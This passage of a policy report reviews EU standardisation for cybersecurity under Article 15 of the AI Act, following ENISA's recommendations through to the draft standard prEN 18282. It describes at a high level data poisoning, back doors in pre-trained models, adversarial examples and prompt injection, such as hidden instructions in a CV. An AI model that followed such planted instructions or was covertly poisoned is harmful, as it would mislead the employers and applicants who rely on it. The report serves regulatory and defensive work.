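According to NIST, three approaches have held up better, but each has drawbacks. Developers can add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data, which takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. They can add random noise to an input many times and take the most frequent answer, which guarantees the result for some inputs as long as the attacker's change stays below a certain size. Or they can prove mathematically that small changes will not alter the result, which is hard to do for large models. In 2025 NIST still considered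 resisting evasion while keeping accuracy an open problem. Draft Article 15 required an appropriate level of both accuracy and security, so a standard would have to specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for security.

In Recommendation 6, ENISA asks for research funding, for researchers to consider standardisation in their work, and for systematic benchmarking that puts different defences through the same tests. Benchmarking is the most useful of these for Article 15, because a standard can require a result on an agreed test without prescribing how to achieve it.

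The report's main example of a technological gap is continuous learning, in which a system keeps retraining on data from its own use. Suppose the CV-screening program learns every night from the day's applications and the recruiters' decisions. Someone who can influence those decisions can poison the model a little each day, and the company has only hours to check the new data. Because the model keeps changing, the results of a test on Monday may no longer hold by Friday.

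Bezombes and colleagues thought that continuous learning in high-risk uses would require continuous checks of data quality, monitoring, risk assessment and validation, and "continuous certification if needed". They considered this feasible in concept, but how to do it was still a matter for research. They also admitted that "continuous learning" was a vague term, since nobody had settled how often a system must retrain to qualify. A program updated every six months could probably go through an ordinary test each time.

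Data poisoning was a real danger well before 2023. NIST describes how Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks relied on the system being updated with what the attackers sent.

The draft Act had a partial answer, which Bezombes and colleagues do not discuss. A high-risk system needed a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider had determined in advance and documented at the first assessment did not count as substantial. The law now in force keeps this rule, as *Update Opacity* (2026) explains. The company could describe its nightly retraining and the expected changes in performance at the first assessment, and avoid a new assessment after each retraining. But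 it cannot know in advance what an attacker will put into the data.

### The people who assess AI systems

Bezombes and colleagues found no standards that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the skills needed by organisations that audit, test or certify AI systems. These skills matter because even a good test is of little use if the person running it does not understand the attack. An ISO/IEC project on auditors of AI management systems was in preparation, but they could not tell whether it would be sufficient. In recommendation 7, they ask for support for standards on both the tools and the competences of assessors.

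General information security was ahead of AI in this area, since the ISO/IEC 27000 series already contained requirements for bodies that certify security management systems and for the competence of security professionals. Draft Article 33 required notified bodies, the outside assessors, to have staff with knowledge of the relevant AI technologies, but it provided no way to measure that knowledge. ENISA warned that incompetent bodies could make bad assessments and even "bias the market", presumably because products with undeserved certificates would compete with products that had earned theirs.

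The report discusses the skills gap mainly in relation to notified bodies, but under the draft Act the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, would assess their own systems. The gap was therefore at least as serious inside these companies. Recommendation 7 covers them too, since it refers to all "actors performing conformity assessment".

ENISA notes twice that the importance of some gaps depends on how conformity assessment would be organised. This is partly reasonable. A provider that only has to document sensible precautions against adversarial examples can do so without an agreed measure of robustness, but an assessor who has to confirm a certain level of resistance can't do the assessment without one. However, draft Article 43 had already settled who would carry out the assessments. The open questions were mostly about methods, which the missing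 standards were supposed to provide.

### Overlapping cybersecurity laws

Recommendation 8 is to ensure coherence between the AI Act and other EU legislation on cybersecurity. One such law is the Cybersecurity Act, whose certificates offered a second route to the presumption of conformity. Bezombes and colleagues wanted the AI Act and any future certification scheme for AI to take account of each other. They also wanted the two laws' governance systems to work together so that national authorities would not duplicate work.

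The other was the Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022. It set cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", which include much ordinary software and connected hardware. A company that sold a CV-screening program for employers to install on networked computers could have had to meet security requirements under both this law and the AI Act.

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* says only that the proposed Cyber Resilience Act might affect the AI Act and the need for standards. It does not mention that the proposal already contained a rule connecting the two laws. Under Article 8 of the proposal, a high-risk AI system that met the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements would also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrated the level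 of protection Article 15 required. This could have spared the manufacturer from proving compliance twice. It also meant that general standards for digital products might have to cover protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples.

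## 2023 to December 2026: the final law and the standards written since

### The first request and the longer Article 15

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first formal standardisation request on AI on 22 May 2023 (the date in iTeh Standards' *M/593*), ten weeks after ENISA published its report. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the committees had to begin writing standards for a law whose wording could change.

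In the version of the cybersecurity clause that StandICT.eu quotes, the Commission wanted protection against attacks on training data, trained models and the "underlying ICT infrastructure". The drafters also had to take account of the security requirements in the proposed Cyber Resilience Act.

Later in 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which gives guiding principles for meeting the draft Act's cybersecurity requirement. The first is that the requirement applies to the whole AI system and not directly to the model inside it. The second is that a provider needs a security risk assessment to comply. The third is that the provider should combine proven security practices with controls made for AI throughout the system's life.

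Under the last principle, a system can comply even if its model is hard to protect, as long as other measures reduce the risk enough. For the CV-screening program, a recruiter's check of the top-ranked CVs might be such a measure. The Joint Research Centre added that this would not always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI techniques might be unable to comply until better defences existed. ENISA had described the same immature defences mainly as a problem for standards bodies. The Joint Research Centre's version is harsher on providers, because some products may have to stay off the market.

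The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The main rule on cybersecurity is now Article 15(5), which is broader than the draft:

| Text | Attacks and weaknesses named | What the measures must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Prevent and control |
| 2024 law | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |

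Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components. If the CV-screening company builds on a model it downloaded, it now has to consider whether someone planted a back door in that model. It also has to consider the competitor copying the program by submitting thousands of invented CVs, an attack the draft covered poorly. Under the new verbs, a company needs a way to notice an attack and repair the damage, as well as to keep attackers out.

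The final Article 15 still contains no thresholds or test methods, and the measures are still required only "where appropriate". Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it names accuracy and robustness, not cybersecurity, which could be covered only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

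### 2025: a second request and a shorter procedure

CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission in September 2024 that work on the standards was significantly delayed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one based on the final law. It kept the ten subjects and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

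This deadline was not realistic for cybersecurity. The catalogue entry for the planned standard listed 27 August 2025 as the target for starting the public enquiry, four days before the finished standard was due. The enquiry started in May 2026.

Several instructions in the new request correspond to gaps that ENISA had found, although the request does not cite ENISA's report. All the standards must use common terms. CEN and CENELEC must keep the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent with each other, and must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. The standards may include specifications for particular sectors. They should also address systems that keep learning after sale, which ENISA had used as its main example of a technological gap.

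The European Commission also defined the "state of the art" that standards have to reflect as technical capability that experts accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research, so providers don't have to adopt unproven defences against adversarial examples. But the definition doesn't cover what a provider should do when every known defence is unproven.

In October 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to publish key standards directly after a positive public enquiry, without a Formal Vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Normally, national members vote on a draft at the enquiry, the committee revises it in response to comments, and the members then hold a Formal Vote on the result. The board also asked for small drafting groups of experts already active in the committee. Two weeks earlier, it had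 postponed new projects unconnected with the Commission's request.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure" and says the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The weakness is that when JTC 21 skips the Formal Vote, it leaves their comments for the next version of the standard. If a security researcher shows during the enquiry that a recommended test misses a common attack, but enough members still vote in favour, the first edition could include the faulty test. Providers could then use the standard to claim compliance once the Commission had cited it. The Commission's check before citation would be the main remaining chance to catch the error.

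The small drafting groups have a similar drawback. They probably work faster than a full committee, but they include only experts who are already active, which excludes the outsiders critics said were missing.

### prEN 18282: the draft standard on cybersecurity

ENISA's annex of March 2023 listed no JTC 21 standard dedicated to the cybersecurity of AI. A JTC 21 working group has since drafted one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", to support Article 15(5). The draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026.

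Under the draft, the provider starts with the system's circumstances, including where it will operate and which assets need protection. The provider then identifies the vulnerabilities specific to AI, the threats that could exploit them, and the resulting risks. After that, it selects measures, tests them, and documents the whole process, including the instructions for use.

For the CV-screening program, the company might record that anyone can upload a CV and that applicants swap tips online. The model's sensitivity to synonyms would be a vulnerability, and an applicant who exploits it would be a threat. The risk would depend on how often applicants are likely to try this and how much harm an undeserved interview would do.

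This is close to the system-specific analysis that ENISA had recommended. The draft defines cybersecurity risk as a security analyst would, by the size of the possible loss and the probability of an incident. The results feed into the provider's general risk management, so the provider does not need a separate risk management system for security.

The clause on measures follows the law closely. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each. The CV-screening company might prevent poisoning by accepting training data only from known suppliers, and detect it by looking for rare phrases that always come with high scores. CEN-CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences. A human check on surprising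 results could be one.

The testing clause has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and for red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. It also has headings for acceptance criteria and for what the attacker is assumed to know. That assumption can greatly change a test's result, because an applicant who sees only a rejection letter knows far less about the model than a former employee who kept a copy of it. If the acceptance criteria include measurable thresholds, an employer could finally compare the security of two CV-screening programs.

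#### What the draft leaves out

prEN 18282 covers only the security problems that are specific to AI. Conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords, remains necessary but is outside the scope. The draft has no normative references, meaning other standards that a user must follow in order to comply with it. An annex recommends including AI in the company's information security management, but the annex is informative and so not binding.

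This division of labour is sensible, since other committees already write standards for servers and passwords, but it leaves the presumption of conformity incomplete. Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit the system's vulnerabilities, including those unrelated to machine learning. An intruder who used a stolen administrator password to change the CV-screening model would be attacking a system that the article protects, through a weakness that prEN 18282 does not address. The provider would need other evidence for that part of the requirement. Under the 2025 request, each standard must state in an annex which legal requirements it covers only partially.

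ENISA saw AI as essentially software, which suggested providing guidance on existing standards first and writing new AI standards where necessary. JTC 21 has written the new standard but has largely left it to others to explain how the existing ones apply to AI.

Under the draft's principle on immature techniques, a provider can use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation. This avoids requiring defences that researchers may soon break. But a provider that uses the exception must again defend its own choice to an authority. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate, though providers will probably use the exception most for the attacks where such criteria are hardest to write.

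#### Names for the attacks

The draft's definition of data poisoning includes a note that the attack can also be called "data manipulation". ENISA had asked for this link in 2023, though there is no evidence that the note came from its request. The note may not help much, because it refers to ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. In that standard, data manipulation means almost any processing of data, such as calculating an applicant's average grade, and has nothing to do with attacks.

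Other definitions are more useful. The Act does not define "model flaws", but CEN-CENELEC describe them as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. The wording is still unsettled, since the definition refers to a weakness "that is exploited" while, according to a note below it, flaws exist independently of attacks. The draft also extends data poisoning beyond training data to material a system retrieves while running.

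The draft defines two forms of prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker gives instructions to the system, and in the indirect form, the attacker hides them in data that the system will process later. An applicant who puts invisible instructions in a CV could arguably fall under either, because the CV is both the applicant's own input and a document for the system to read. The clause on measures covers threats to generative AI under a single heading, in slightly more than a page at most, and gives data poisoning about twice as much space.

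#### The enquiry

National bodies ran the consultation separately. The ballot lasted twelve weeks, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), the Serbian record of the draft. Comments closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), and on 15 July in Germany. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80. At this stage outsiders could read the full text rather than judge drafts by their titles, but they had to pay for it and had about two months to comment.

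The catalogue entry does not give the result of the vote. It lists the standard as unpublished and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires on 28 February.

### 2026: later duties and the first finished standards

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements for recruitment software and other stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The twelve-week ballot on prEN 18282 ended within days of that date, so providers would have had to comply with Article 15(5) without a finished standard. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

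If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027, the CV-screening company will have almost eleven months to apply it. The presumption of conformity will start later, when the Commission cites the standard.

In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC expected the public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, to open within weeks. The Commission cited the standard about a year later, in October 2026, as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in spring 2027. However, one case is a weak basis for a forecast, and a standard on attacks may be harder to assess than one on management.

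EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, to support the Article 17 duty to have a quality management system. It may help the CV-screening company control changes and keep records, but it does not give the company a presumption that its program resists adversarial examples. Bezombes and colleagues had noted the same limit for ISO 9001.

Standards for conventional cybersecurity have also progressed. On 18 November 2026 CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* says it sets out general security principles for digital products from design to the end of their use. More than 30 other standards are in preparation, many for particular types of product.

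These standards matter for AI because meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can still count towards the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission proposed this connection in 2022, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act kept it. The company could use the general standards for passwords, updates and servers, and prEN 18282 for poisoning and adversarial examples.

This combination would fill much of the gap in prEN 18282, but not for every provider. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote services that support them. A CV-screening program that employers use only through a website might not count as such a product, in which case its provider would have to show in some other way that its servers are secure.

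ETSI has produced EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, developed from the British code of practice. The Commission addressed its AI standardisation requests only to CEN and CENELEC, so following ETSI's standard creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard could still help providers explain their security choices, especially while prEN 18282 is unfinished.

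### The dispute over openness

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how AI standards were being written. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the principles of openness and accountability should apply to their drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public.

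In its reply, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the results. However, it described standard-setting as a private activity driven by the market and based on consensus, and said it had no power to interfere with technical content that met the law's objectives. It had earlier told the group that the responsible department did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

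The Commission had seven observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. It described the other two, one of whom came from the cybersecurity policy unit, as less actively involved. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. This suggests that the Commission can check whether a standard fits the law, but it is less clear how much security expertise it will apply to prEN 18282.

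The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also encouraged the Commission to push those bodies to be more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

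These are suggestions, so CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish their working documents. ENISA's difficulty in reading unfinished standards could therefore recur in the next such survey. Openness is also useful for security, because researchers who break defences for a living are well placed to find a weak test, and many of them do not sit on standards committees.

### What has happened to the eight recommendations

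Progress on ENISA's recommendations has been uneven. ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on threats to AI systems, was at an early stage in 2023 and still a draft in May 2026, when prEN 18282 cited it. A standard for assessors, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, but does not establish whether an assessor can test a model against adversarial examples. In its 2025 request, the Commission asked for conformity assessment procedures but did not mention the assessors' skills.

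| ENISA's recommendation | Done by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared terms, including names for attacks | The 2025 request requires common terms; prEN 18282 defines the main attacks | A finished ISO/IEC 27090; one meaning of "risk" across EU laws |
| 2. Guidance on applying software security standards to AI | ETSI EN 304 223; a non-binding annex in prEN 18282 | Guidance within the harmonised standards on conventional security for AI |
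| 3. Standards that reflect machine learning, with metrics, tests and lineage | prEN 18282 has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria | The final standard; none of its headings mentions lineage |
| 4. Liaison between AI and cybersecurity committees | A JTC 21 working group for joint work on cybersecurity; an order to keep related standards coherent | Proof that the separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity agree |
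| 5. Analysis of each system, with sectoral standards where needed | prEN 18282 starts from the system's circumstances and risks | Sectoral detail, since prEN 18282 applies to all sectors |
| 6. Research and benchmarking | Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks | Mature defences for every type of system, as prEN 18282 acknowledges |
| 7. Tools and skills for assessors | ISO/IEC 42006, for auditors of management systems | A comparable standard for people who test the security of AI models |
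| 8. Coherence with other cybersecurity laws | Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act; the certificate route in the AI Act | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act standards |
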